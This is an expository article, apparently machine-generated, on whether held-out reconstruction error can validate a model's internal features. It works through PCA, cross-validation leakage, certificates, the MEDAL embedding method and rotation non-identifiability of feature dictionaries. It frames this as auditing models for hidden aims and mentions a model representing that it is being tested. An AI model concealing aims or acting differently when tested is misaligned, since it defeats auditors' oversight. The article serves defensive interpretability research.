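# Held-out reconstruction error as a test of whether a model's internal features can be trusted for auditing

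## What reconstruction error measures

Reconstruction error is the distance between a piece of data and the copy that a compression method rebuilds from a shorter description of it. Statisticians have long used it to judge summaries of large datasets. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have used it to judge tools that break a network's internal state into parts a person can read. It takes little computation, and it needs no labels because the copy is compared with the original data.

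A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each position in the text. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, this vector has 2,304 entries. An auditor is anyone who inspects a model to find out whether it has aims or knowledge that its outputs do not reveal. Auditors can record activations exactly, but interpreting them is harder. Most researchers suppose that a model represents properties of the text, such as its language or topic, as directions in the space of activations, and they call these properties features. Nobody has a list of the features, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) describes this lack of ground truth as the central difficulty in deciding whether a proposed interpretation is meaningful.

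Reconstruction error is an attractive substitute for the missing list because a description that lets an auditor rebuild an activation cannot have left much out. How far this inference holds depends on what the error measures.

### Codes, copies and distortion

An autoencoder consists of two functions. The encoder f turns a vector x into a code z = f(x), and the decoder g turns the code back into a vector x̂ = g(z). Training adjusts both functions to make x̂ close to x, under some restriction that rules out plain copying, most simply a code with fewer entries than x. The usual measure of closeness is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², which adds up the squared differences over all entries. Averaging it over data that played no part in training gives the held-out reconstruction error:

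error = E‖x − g(f(x))‖²

where E stands for the average over the held-out data. Holding data out matters because a flexible decoder can memorise its training examples and rebuild them well while doing badly on everything else.

The raw number is hard to interpret, since some layers produce much larger activations than others. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of the laziest possible decoder, one that ignores the code and always outputs the mean activation. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, is

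FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means reconstruction no better than predicting the mean. On held-out data, the FVE can be negative if the decoder does worse than the mean. Many papers call the same quantity explained variance, and some instead report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 − FVE.

The squared distance is an example of a distortion measure, a function d(x, x̂) that assigns a non-negative penalty to each pair of original and copy. Claude Shannon founded rate-distortion theory to determine how far a signal can be compressed when some loss is acceptable. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per symbol that keeps the average penalty at or below D. For a Gaussian signal of variance σ² under squared error, R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each extra bit per symbol cuts the achievable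 distortion by a factor of four.

Two properties of distortion also matter for auditing. First, the engineer chooses how to measure it, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two codes. Second, it depends only on the original and the copy, so codes that yield the same copies score the same, however unreadable they are. *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning* (Charte, Charte and colleagues, 2020) lists reconstruction metrics as a standard way to evaluate learned features, but also notes that the basic training objective promotes faithful reconstructions regardless of the codes.

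### Principal component analysis

The classical case is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. To encode a vector using k components, PCA subtracts the dataset's mean and records the vector's coordinate along each of the first k directions. To decode, it multiplies each direction by its coordinate, sums the results and adds back the mean.

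PCA thus has one function that turns a vector into its code and another that turns the code back into a vector. Both work on new vectors, so the analyst can fit the directions on one part of the data and measure the error on another. Many popular methods for drawing two-dimensional plots of data lack these functions. *MEDAL* (Chang, Zikry and Allen, 2026) supplies them by training an autoencoder to reproduce the coordinates of a given plot, called the teacher embedding.

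If data have a mean of zero and three uncorrelated directions with variances 6, 3 and 1, the total variance is 10. Keeping the top two components discards the direction with variance 1, so the average error is 1, the FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 and the FVU is 0.1. Keeping only the top component raises the error to 3 + 1 = 4 and lowers the FVE to 0.6. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the error in matrix form as tr[(I − P)Σ], where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, P is the projection onto the kept directions, and the trace "tr" adds up the variance that the projection misses. The formula holds for any fixed projection, including one fitted on other data.

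An average can hide large errors on individual vectors. The code reconstructs (3, −1, 0.5) as (3, −1, 0), with a squared error of 0.25, but it reconstructs (0, 0, 3) as (0, 0, 0) and loses it completely. If the third direction is where the model represents that it is being tested, a code with an FVE of 0.9 would contain nothing about the one property the auditor wanted to check. Variance measures how widely activations spread along a direction, not what the model uses that direction for.

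The simplest autoencoder also learns PCA. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied an autoencoder whose encoder B and decoder A are both plain matrices, with a code of p entries. They proved that the squared error has a single minimum in terms of the combined map AB, where AB is the projection onto the first p principal directions. All other points where the gradient vanishes are saddle points, so training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum. Bourlard and Kamp had analysed the same linear network in 1988 using the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. At the minimum, the distortion on a new vector is exactly its distance from the principal subspace.

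The decoder A and the encoder B are never unique. For any invertible matrix C, the decoder AC and the encoder C⁻¹B give the same product, and therefore the same copies and the same error. Baldi and Hornik expected ordinary training to end at a rather random-looking C, and thought this was the main reason earlier experimenters had missed the connection with PCA. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, likewise notes that the weights span the principal subspace but are not the principal components, which take a further step to recover.

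### Why a lower held-out error does not pick the right model

Choosing the number of PCA components by held-out reconstruction error does not work, although held-out error can guide the choice of model size in supervised learning, where a model predicts a label. There, held-out error usually falls as the model grows and then rises once the model begins to fit noise, so the lowest point marks a sensible size.

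The reason is visible in the formula for a single test vector. With the mean subtracted, and with p₁ to p_k standing for the kept directions (each of length one, all at right angles), the error is

‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x‖² − (p₁·x)² − … − (p_k·x)²

Each new component subtracts another square from the error. Squares are never negative, so the error cannot rise for any test vector or new direction. Even a random direction would lower it. When there are as many components as entries in x, the error is zero, even if some of those components are only noise.

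What goes wrong is that the test vector helps to compute its own code. Bro, Kjeldahl and colleagues (2008), in *Cross-validation of component models*, reviewed the common schemes and found that most of them break the basic requirement of cross-validation, namely that a prediction be independent of the thing predicted. Russo, Li and Villez (2019), in *Automatic dimensionality selection for principal component analysis models with the ignorance score*, call it a form of data leakage. Camacho Paez and Ferrer Riquelme (2012), in *Cross-validation in PCA models with the element-wise k-fold (ekf) algorithm*, put the leak into a formula. The rebuilt value of entry m is

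x̂_m = α_m x_m + (a weighted sum of the other entries)

and the weight α_m, which lies between 0 and 1, grows with the number of components. At α_m = 1 the "prediction" of x_m is simply x_m.

A remedy follows directly: hide each entry before predicting it. In the element-wise scheme that Camacho Paez and Ferrer Riquelme analyse, one sets a single entry of the test vector to zero (the mean), encodes and decodes the altered vector, and compares the result with the true value of the hidden entry. The ordinary scheme, which holds out whole vectors, goes by the name row-wise. Consider data with two correlated entries, whose first principal direction runs diagonally so that both entries have equal weight, and the test vector (2, 1):

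| Components kept | Row-wise squared error | Element-wise squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |

When each row has two entries, a one-component model can use either entry to help predict the other. A two-component model copies each entry from the input, so it can't predict an entry that is hidden. The element-wise error, measured on hidden entries, is therefore lowest at one component, while the row-wise error, measured on held-out rows that the model sees in full, keeps falling when the second is added.

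Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, split the data matrix into four blocks and hide one of them. The hidden block A is in the top left corner, with B beside it, C below it and D diagonally opposite. They fit a k-component approximation to D alone and predict A as B D_k⁺ C, where D_k⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of that approximation. The prediction uses no entry of A. It is exact if the full matrix and D both have rank k, meaning that k components describe them completely. In their simulations, hiding half the rows and half the columns worked well. Their analysis suggests that hiding smaller blocks leads to too many components and hiding larger ones to too few.

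These remedies have a drawback, because they measure how well the entries predict one another. If each direction in the earlier data, with variances 6, 3 and 1, is one recorded entry, then the entries are uncorrelated and none helps to predict another. The element-wise error is therefore 10 whether one keeps no components or all three, even though two components preserve 90 percent of the variance. Camacho Paez and Ferrer Riquelme warn for this reason that the element-wise method can discard components with important information. Russo and colleagues report that the literature still recommends row-wise scoring when the purpose is compression, even though row-wise scoring can never produce a minimum. They propose treating PCA as a probability model and scoring how likely it makes each held-out vector.

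Tests on neural networks generally use the row-wise score, in which the encoder receives the entire activation before the decoder rebuilds it. Holding out data still protects against a decoder that has memorised its training set, and comparing two codes of the same size still indicates how much each retains. But the score is meaningful only to the extent that some restriction on the code prevents it from copying the activation. In a sparse autoencoder, whose code is wider than the activation, the restriction is that only a few entries may be active at once.

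Even when the code size is fixed, reconstruction error is not a reliable guide to structure. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with two planted directions, u and v. Their strengths are dependent but uncorrelated, as a number and its square can be. PCA finds u because it has extra variance, but cannot detect v, which has no more variance than the background noise.

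They then compared two autoencoders with a single code entry each. The linear one is equivalent to PCA and recovers only u. The nonlinear one can recover both u and v, provided its nonlinearity suits the way the two strengths depend on each other. The linear autoencoder must still have the lower held-out error, because no other reconstruction confined to a single line can have a lower average squared error than PCA's. Choosing between the two by held-out error would therefore select the one that missed half of the planted structure. The model is deliberately tiny, and a larger nonlinear autoencoder need not have the higher error, but the example shows that lower error does not always mean better features. Conde Mendes and colleagues suggest testing each code on a small set of examples with labels that depend on v, which an auditor who does not know that v exists would not have.

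### Three standards of faithfulness

When people call a reading of a model's activations faithful, they may have any of three standards in mind.

*Informational faithfulness* means that the code keeps the information in the activation. Reconstruction error measures this directly, but it weights the information by variance.

*Behavioural faithfulness* means that the model behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction instead of the original activation. To test it, one replaces the activation at some layer with its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers compute as usual and compares the predictions. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses the word in this sense and explicitly sets aside what individual features mean.

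*Feature-level faithfulness* means that each entry of the code, or each claim in a description, matches something the model itself represents. An auditor who reports that "the model represents this request as a test" relies on this standard. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders, makes the same distinction between recovering a plausible decomposition and showing that the model uses it.

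A code can have a high FVE and still destroy the model's behaviour. For the data with variances 6, 3 and 1, the two-component code has an FVE of 0.9, but it destroys the behaviour if the model's later layers use only the third direction. In that case, a code that kept only the third direction would leave the behaviour intact with an FVE of 0.1.

A code can also preserve the information without giving each feature its own entry. Suppose the first direction stands for "this text is in French" and the second for "this text is about law", with strengths z₁ and z₂, and the code records the mixtures a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The decoder can undo the mixing, so the reconstructions don't change and the FVE is still 0.9. But a French text with no legal content, z = (2, 0), and an English text about law, z = (0, 2), both give a = 1.41. An auditor who had seen mostly French examples might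 label this entry "French", and would then report French in an English contract. The other entry mixes the same two properties with one sign reversed, so it doesn't isolate either property. Gupte and colleagues show for linear autoencoders in general that such a rotation of the code doesn't change the reconstruction. It can, however, spread a property from one entry across many.

### What a certificate is

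All the errors so far are averages over a particular held-out sample. An auditor who wants a guarantee needs a statement about data outside that sample, such as a certificate. A certificate is a bound, computed from a held-out sample under stated assumptions, that holds with a stated probability for the whole distribution of inputs.

The simplest certificate rests on Hoeffding's inequality. Let a loss always lie within an interval of width Δ, and let R̂ be its average over N independent held-out examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average R satisfies

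R ≤ R̂ + Δ √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

An auditor can divide the squared error of each reconstruction by the total variance and cap the result at 1, so that Δ = 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added margin is about 0.012. If the sample average is 0.10, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that the true average of the capped error is below 0.113. The cap is necessary because squared errors have no upper limit, but it makes all errors above 1 count equally, however large they are.

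The guarantee holds only if the autoencoder is fixed before anyone draws the held-out sample and the examples are independent draws from a single distribution. Neighbouring words in a document are not independent, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal cut text into sequences and sample the sequences at random. The bound covers only inputs from that distribution, so a certificate computed on web text does not extend to the unusual prompts that an auditor may care about most. A bound can also be true but too loose to be useful. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound on a language model's loss non-vacuous only if it is lower than the loss of a predictor that gives every possible next token the same probability.

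A certificate also covers only the quantity that was averaged. It certifies informational faithfulness if the loss is reconstruction error, and behavioural faithfulness if the loss is the change in the model's predictions. An auditor cannot compute a loss for feature-level faithfulness on a held-out example, because scoring a reading as right or wrong requires a list of the true features, which nobody has.

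## MEDAL: testing an embedding that is already known

To see the structure of thousands of cells or images, analysts often plot them as points on a plane. The two most popular methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both try to place points close together if they are neighbours in the original data, and biologists infer cell types and their relationships from the result. Such a map, or embedding, gives each data point a short code whose coordinates are known in advance, so it is a good place to test what we can learn about a representation from held-out reconstruction error.

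### Why t-SNE and UMAP had no held-out test

Unlike PCA, t-SNE has no formula for a point's code. It treats the coordinates y₁ to yₙ of all the data points as unknowns and adjusts them together to minimise

−2 Σ vᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + log Σ wₖₗ, with wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

where vᵢⱼ measures how similar points i and j are in the original data. The first term pulls similar points together, and the second pushes all points apart. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count for each point. UMAP has a similar setting, n_neighbors.

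The procedure outputs a list of coordinates but no rule for computing them. To place a new point, the analyst has to run the optimisation again, which also moves the old points. Held-out reconstruction needs such a rule, as well as a way to convert a position on the map back to a data vector, which the procedure doesn't generally provide either.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, supplied the forward map, which places a new point in an existing embedding. They keep the existing coordinates fixed and put the new point where the loss is lowest. This works if one point hardly affects the rest, and in their tests on 1,000 to 5,000 points, deleting a point changed the embedding by about 3 to 7 percent. However, the resulting function can jump. When they moved a new point along the line between the centres of two overlapping clusters,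 a step of one percent of the way, near the middle, shifted its embedded position from one side of the embedding to the other.

Other researchers have trained neural networks to produce t-SNE or UMAP coordinates directly. Chang and colleagues point out that most of these networks have no decoder, and that they create a new map instead of reproducing the one the analyst has already drawn and interpreted.

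### Distilling a map into an autoencoder

MEDAL keeps the analyst's map and builds the two missing functions around it. The analyst first splits the data into a training part and a held-out part, and then runs t-SNE, UMAP or any other method on the training part alone. This gives each training vector xᵢ its teacher coordinates zᵢ. The next step is to train an autoencoder, called the student, with an encoder e and a decoder d. Training solves

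minimise (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ))‖² subject to (1/n) Σ ‖e(xᵢ) − zᵢ‖² ≤ ε

The quantity to minimise is the reconstruction error, and the constraint says that the code must match the teacher's coordinates to within a tolerance ε. Transferring the teacher's behaviour to a student in this way is called distillation. Neural networks are hard to train under a strict constraint, so in practice Chang and colleagues minimise a weighted sum:

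λ · (1/n) Σ ‖e(xᵢ) − zᵢ‖² + (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ))‖²

A larger λ puts more weight on the match. MEDAL tries values from 10 to 10,000, keeps one that reliably brings the mismatch below 9 × 10⁻⁶, and discards any run that doesn't meet this threshold. Before training, each teacher map is centred and rescaled so that the mean squared distance from the centre is 1. The threshold therefore allows a typical displacement of 0.003, or 0.3 percent of the map's radius.

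Finally, the encoder places each held-out vector on the map, and the decoder rebuilds it from that position. The vector's score is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. To compare several teachers, the analyst distils each one several times into the same student architecture and averages the scores of the successful runs.

A large enough student can match the training coordinates by memorising them. Chang and colleagues cite a theorem that a network with two hidden layers of widths d₁ and d₂ can memorise any n targets with r entries each, as long as d₁d₂ ≥ 4nr. For 8,000 images mapped to two dimensions, 4nr is 64,000, so two layers of 256 units are enough. The student could therefore match the training coordinates even if the teacher had placed the images at random. Held-out points should reveal such a teacher, because the student would have no basis for placing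 them.

### Why the match must be nearly exact

Suppose for a moment that the student reproduces the teacher's code z perfectly, on new data as well. The best possible decoder returns the average of all data vectors that share a position on the map, written E[x | z]. The error of any actual decoder then splits into two parts:

E‖x − d(z)‖² = E‖x − E[x | z]‖² + E‖E[x | z] − d(z)‖²

The first part comes from information the teacher discarded, which no decoder can recover. The second part comes from the decoder's own failure to fit, which the analyst hopes is small and similar for all teachers.

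This reading is unreliable if the student's code differs from the teacher's. A poorly trained encoder can lose information that the teacher kept, and the loss is then wrongly attributed to the teacher. A student can also keep information that the teacher discarded. Suppose the data has two entries, a whole number x₁ from 0 to 9 and a fraction x₂ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the teacher keeps only x₁. A student whose code is x₁ + x₂/10 can store the fraction after the decimal point, so its decoder rebuilds both entries without error. The teacher would appear to have lost nothing, although it discarded x₂.

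In rescaled units, this student's mismatch is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 45 times the threshold, so MEDAL would reject it. A student that used x₁ + x₂/100 would pass, with a mismatch of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Its decoder would have to react very sharply to tiny changes in the code, which networks do not easily learn. A small tolerance therefore makes it difficult to hide information in the code this way, but does not rule it out.

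On three datasets, raising λ improved the match by orders of magnitude and increased the reconstruction error only modestly. The match covers only the training points. A held-out point has no teacher coordinates to compare with, and its position depends on how the student interpolates between the training points.

### PCA as the teacher

The correct reconstruction error is unknown for most teachers. PCA is an exception because it has its own decoder, and Chang and colleagues used it to check the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compared PCA itself, an ordinary autoencoder with no teacher, a linear student of PCA, and a nonlinear student of PCA, using 10,000 images of 784 pixels each and a range of code sizes.

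The linear student's error matched PCA's at every code size, so requiring the student to match a teacher did not distort the score. With moderate and large codes, the nonlinear student reconstructed the images better than PCA did, because its more flexible decoder recovered more from the same coordinates. The score therefore depends on both the teacher and the student.

The ordinary autoencoder did best with very small codes, as expected, since it can use its whole code for reconstruction. But at moderate and large sizes, the nonlinear student sometimes had lower error on both the training and test data. The ordinary autoencoder had the same architecture and could have reached the student's solution, so its training must have stopped short of the lowest error it could achieve. Chang and colleagues suggest that a good teacher stabilizes training. If so, some differences between teachers may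 reflect how easy they are to learn from as well as how much information they keep.

### Choosing a map for digits and cells

On MNIST, Chang and colleagues drew UMAP maps with different neighbourhood sizes and used held-out error to choose a size of 35. With 186 neighbours, several digit classes crowded into nearby regions. With 6, the map broke into fragments and some held-out digits landed far from their own class. Its reconstruction error was low on the training images and much higher on new ones, which is a sign of overfitting. An analyst choosing by eye could easily have preferred this map, because its classes looked sharper on the training images.

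The second dataset records the activity of 33,391 genes in 25,052 single cells from Hydra, a small freshwater polyp. The data were first reduced to 500 principal components. A rule that accepts settings within one standard error of the lowest error then selected a perplexity of 499 for t-SNE. The resulting map separated the animal's three major cell lineages and placed held-out cells in the right ones. At perplexity 5 the map was fragmented and held-out cells were more scattered, while at 4,999 distinct populations were squeezed together. A third dataset, of 23,822 cells from the mouse neocortex, showed the same pattern, with a selected perplexity of 53 and extremes of 5 and 1,241.

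In all three cases the error has a minimum at a moderate setting. The code always has two entries, so a larger neighbourhood gives the student no extra capacity to copy the input, whereas in PCA the held-out error never rises as components are added. This advantage disappears when the score is used to choose the number of dimensions, as Chang and colleagues also did. They note that for PCA the score can favour more components than the usual visual rule.

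Each held-out point has its own error, so the errors can also be plotted on the map. Badly written or ambiguous digits had high errors on MNIST. On Hydra, high errors were concentrated in the nematocytes (stinging cells), the epithelial cells of the basal disk, which the animal uses to attach itself, and the male germline cells. In the neocortex, they were concentrated in endothelial and other non-neuronal cells.

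The same Hydra cell types had unusually high reconstruction error on a t-SNE map with perplexity 5 and on a UMAP map. Chang and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the error reflects biology rather than an artifact of one map. It also weakens the case that any particular map is at fault. A cell type can be hard to reconstruct because its cells vary a great deal or because the decoder saw few examples of it, and either would raise the error on every map. Comparing each cell's error with that of an ordinary autoencoder of the same size would help separate these causes from distortion by the teacher.

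### Cells from a second animal

Once the student is trained, the map is fixed, and data from other sources can be added to it. Chang and colleagues tested this on about 48,000 retinal cells from three macaques. They built the map from the first animal's training cells, then added two batches, one of held-out cells from the first animal and one that mixed these with cells from the second.

The first animal's cells landed in the expected positions with low errors. The second animal's cells landed in a displaced region with higher errors, even though neither the encoder nor the score used labels identifying the animal each cell came from. Errors increased most in microglia, endothelial cells and pericytes, which are immune and blood-vessel cells that plausibly differ more between individuals than neurons do. Errors were also higher for the third animal's cells on the first animal's map, and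 for the first animal's cells on a map built from the second animal's cells.

The UMAP software can also place new cells on an existing map, but it returns only their coordinates, and cells from the other animals could look well integrated there. Liu and colleagues had found a related problem in t-SNE. They used features from an image network trained on ten classes of objects to map ordinary test images together with photographs of textures. Some textures landed inside tidy clusters of deer, trucks or automobiles. Their perturbation score, which measures how far a point moves on the map when its input changes moderately, detected the misplaced textures with an average AUROC of 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a random texture scores higher than a random ordinary image, and guessing gives 0.5.

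The macaque experiment shows a difference in error between groups of cells. To act on a single high error, an analyst would need a threshold and the rate of false alarms on familiar cells. The analyst also cannot tell from the error whether a difference is biological or technical, such as a change in how the laboratory prepared the samples. Some shifts barely change the error. If a new animal had twice the usual proportion of a well-reconstructed cell type, each of those cells would still have a low error. All these cases involve a change in the data, which is a different problem from a change in the model that produces the data.

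### Other measures of embedding quality

Most earlier measures compare neighbours before and after the embedding and need no decoder. *EMBEDR* (Johnson, Kath and Mani, 2022) calculates how strongly each cell is tied to every other cell, both in the original data and in the embedding, and measures the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate the difference expected by chance, it also embeds artificial data in which each gene's values are drawn independently, which destroys the relationships between genes. Each cell's p-value is the share of artificial cells that are embedded at least as well as that cell.

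Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, score each cell's reliability by comparing two lists of its distances on the map. Each list covers the nearest half of all cells. The first selects and orders these neighbours by their distance in the original data, and the second by their distance on the map. The correlation between the two lists is the cell's reliability score. They call a cell dubious if its score falls in the lowest 5 percent of scores from shuffled data, and choose the setting with the fewest dubious cells.

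Liu and colleagues' method, which Chang and colleagues call neMDBD, measures instability in the map with a singularity score, which is how sensitive a point's position is to an infinitesimal change in the input. High scores scattered across the map indicate false fragments. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a perplexity near the point where the highest scores stop falling quickly.

Chang and colleagues compared all three with MEDAL and judged the chosen maps by two outside measures. Triplet accuracy is the share of random triples of points whose distances keep their order on the map, and it reflects the overall layout. Neighbour overlap (the Local Continuity Meta-Criterion) compares each point's nearest neighbours in the original data and on the map. The table gives their results for t-SNE, leaving out scDEED because its figures come from a heavily reduced version of the data and are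 not comparable. APOGEE is a set of about 8,000 spectra of stars.

| Data | Method | Perplexity chosen | Triplet accuracy | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | MEDAL | 499 | 0.663 | 0.423 |
| Hydra | EMBEDR | 4,999 | 0.745 | 0.314 |
| Hydra | neMDBD | 5 | 0.636 | 0.386 |
| Neocortex | MEDAL | 53 | 0.683 | 0.528 |
| Neocortex | EMBEDR | 2,729 | 0.796 | 0.486 |
| Neocortex | neMDBD | 5 | 0.587 | 0.454 |
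| MNIST | MEDAL | 793 | 0.680 | 0.383 |
| MNIST | EMBEDR | 5 | 0.654 | 0.425 |
| MNIST | neMDBD | 5 | 0.611 | 0.418 |
| APOGEE | MEDAL | 6 | 0.643 | 0.348 |
| APOGEE | EMBEDR | 499 | 0.742 | 0.264 |
| APOGEE | neMDBD | 3 | 0.648 | 0.391 |

MEDAL's maps kept the most neighbours on the two cell datasets but the fewest on MNIST, where its map had the best overall layout. On the stellar spectra it led on neither measure. It did better with UMAP, keeping clearly more neighbours than EMBEDR on three datasets and about as many on Hydra, where both methods chose the same setting. Low reconstruction error evidently goes with other kinds of quality only some of the time, so it can't replace measuring them.

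The comparison is also less exact than it looks, because each method used its own t-SNE software. On MNIST, EMBEDR and neMDBD both selected perplexity 5, yet their maps differ by 0.043 in triplet accuracy, which is more than some of the other gaps between methods.

The rival methods' choices also don't always match what their inventors found. Chang and colleagues report that scDEED chose a perplexity of 4,999 on Hydra, the top of the range, after they had reduced the data to 4 principal components. Xia and colleagues got 230 on essentially the same dataset, with candidates up to 410, and say that analysts usually keep 20 to 50 components. EMBEDR's tendency to choose high perplexities is better established. Xia and colleagues also saw it choose the largest candidate on Hydra, which they explain by noting that the t-SNE loss tends to fall as perplexity grows.

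Xia and colleagues also provide some independent support for MEDAL's error map. At the perplexity of 40 used in the original Hydra study, scDEED marked many nematocytes and male germline cells as dubious. These are two of the three populations that later stood out in MEDAL. Gene activity suggested that the germline cells form two groups, although the embedding showed them as a continuum.

### From low error to a good embedding

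Chang and colleagues state that the score validates a chosen teacher but doesn't guarantee that the embedding is scientifically correct. If the teacher removes meaningful variation or emphasises false structure, the student reproduces the fault. Reconstruction error will detect some of these faults but can miss others.

Held-out reconstruction error can miss a false split between clusters, such as one in the Hydra map at perplexity 40. The map showed one type of nerve cell, labelled neuron ec1, as two separate clusters, but Xia and colleagues found that the gene activity of the two was hardly distinguishable. A biologist could have concluded from the map that they were two cell types. The split need not raise the error, because the decoder can learn to return the same gene activity at both places, whichever cluster a held-out cell lands in. The error also need not change if the teacher moves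 a whole cluster to the other side of the map, since the decoder learns the new location. People use these maps largely to judge which groups are separate and which are close, and the error barely tests either.

A bad arrangement can also have lower held-out error than a good one. Gerber (2021), in *Saddlepoints in Unsupervised Least Squares*, trained autoencoders whose code was a single number on noisy points along a spiral. A small network fitted the spiral too loosely, a medium one fitted it well, and a large one overfitted, yet the large network had the lowest error on test data. Gerber proves that a curve running through the middle of the data is a saddle point of the error, so some way of bending it always lowers the error, even on new data. In the limit, the curve winds through the whole plane and the error reaches zero.

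The trick is easy to reproduce with decimals. Interleaving the digits of 0.49 and 0.82 gives a single code, 0.4892, from which both numbers can be reconstructed perfectly. But if the first number rises to 0.50, the code rises to 0.5802, about nine times as much, so distances along such a code mean very little.

MEDAL prevents the student from doing this by having the teacher fix the code, but nothing similar protects the analyst's choice between teachers. An ordinary autoencoder with two code entries optimises the same quantity that MEDAL uses for ranking, so as a teacher it would have an advantage even if it arranged the points poorly. The danger is much smaller among t-SNE maps that differ only in perplexity, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together at every setting. The evidence for MEDAL is also best for this use.

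### Conditions for reading the score

Held-out error under MEDAL measures how much of the data an embedding preserves if the following conditions hold:

1. The analyst fits the teacher, and any earlier processing that learns from the data, on the training part only.
2. The student matches the teacher's training coordinates to within the tolerance. The analyst reports how many runs failed, since a teacher that students can rarely match is being judged on its luckiest runs.
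3. All the teachers under comparison have the same number of dimensions and share one student architecture, training procedure and data split. The ranking should also survive a change of student.
4. Squared distance in the original data reflects what the analyst cares about. A rare cell type marked by a few weakly active genes adds little to it.
5. A claim that new data have shifted rests on a comparison with held-out data from the original source, because even familiar points have some error.
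6. The conclusion concerns the information in the map. Claims about separate clusters or the distances between them need a test of their own, such as a return to the original measurements.
7. A teacher exists. MEDAL can attribute the error to an embedding only because someone fixed its coordinates beforehand, and a language model comes with no such coordinates for its features.

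## Why a model trained end to end supplies no known features

A language model has no known feature coordinates because developers train it end to end, adjusting all its weights together to improve a single score for how well it predicts the next token. The score measures only those predictions, so training produces no list of features.

An auditor can still train an autoencoder on the activations, but its error then has two possible causes. The activations may not be sums of features, in which case even a perfect list of features would leave some error, or the autoencoder may have learned the wrong features. In MEDAL, Chang and colleagues separate two similar causes by matching a teacher, but here there is no teacher to match. Dorrell (2026) raises the same question about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asking whether an SAE's strange behavior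 comes from the network or from the SAE itself.

### What training leaves free

Current language models are transformers, networks in which a series of blocks read the activation and add to it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that one can rotate all the activations between blocks without changing any output. The method multiplies every weight matrix that writes to the activation by a rotation matrix Q, and every matrix that reads from it by the transpose Qᵀ, which reverses the rotation. Each block then receives the same numbers as before. Between blocks, the network rescales each activation to a standard length, which still works because rotation preserves length. Some transformers also subtract the average of the entries, which treats one direction differently from the rest. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains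 that one can first move this subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

The individual entries of an activation therefore have no fixed meaning. Features could still exist as directions, since a rotation of the activation space would rotate them too, but the coordinate axes don't show which directions they are.

The last layer has even more freedom. A language model gives token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where x here is the input text, f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a learned vector for the token. For any invertible matrix A, replacing f with Af and g with (Aᵀ)⁻¹g leaves all these products unchanged. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state the known theorem that two models with identical predictions differ only by such a matrix, provided their vectors span the whole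 space.

The matrix A can stretch as well as rotate, and stretching changes the reconstruction error. Suppose the earlier data, with variances 6, 3 and 1, are final activations. Multiplying their third entry by 10 and dividing the matching entry of every token vector by 10 leaves all predictions the same but raises the third variance to 100. The FVE of a code that keeps the first two directions then falls from 0.9 to 9/109, or about 0.08.

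Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models can make nearly identical predictions even when no linear map relates their activations. In their construction, the second model assigns the first model's token vectors to different tokens and moves each activation so that its angle to the correct token's vector stays the same. As the token vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answer, and the divergence between their predictions approaches zero. They also trained image classifiers to similar performance and found that some had substantially different representations.

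### The rotation argument

Even for one model with fixed activations, reconstruction error leaves the features undetermined. Suppose the columns of a dictionary W are the true feature directions, so that x = Wz. Take any rotation Q and define a new dictionary W′ = WQ with codes z′ = Qᵀz. Then

W′z′ = WQQᵀz = Wz

because QQᵀ is the identity. Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction of every vector.

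The earlier mixture of "French" and "law" is, apart from a sign, a turn of both directions by 45 degrees. If "French" starts on the horizontal axis of a plane and "law" on the vertical one, the new directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the codes change as follows:

| Text | Activation | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, not about law | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
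| English, about law | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| French, about law, both weaker | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three activations exactly, although the first entry of the rotated code no longer distinguishes the texts. Rotating by any angle other than 45 degrees would also give exact reconstructions, so infinitely many dictionaries have zero reconstruction error.

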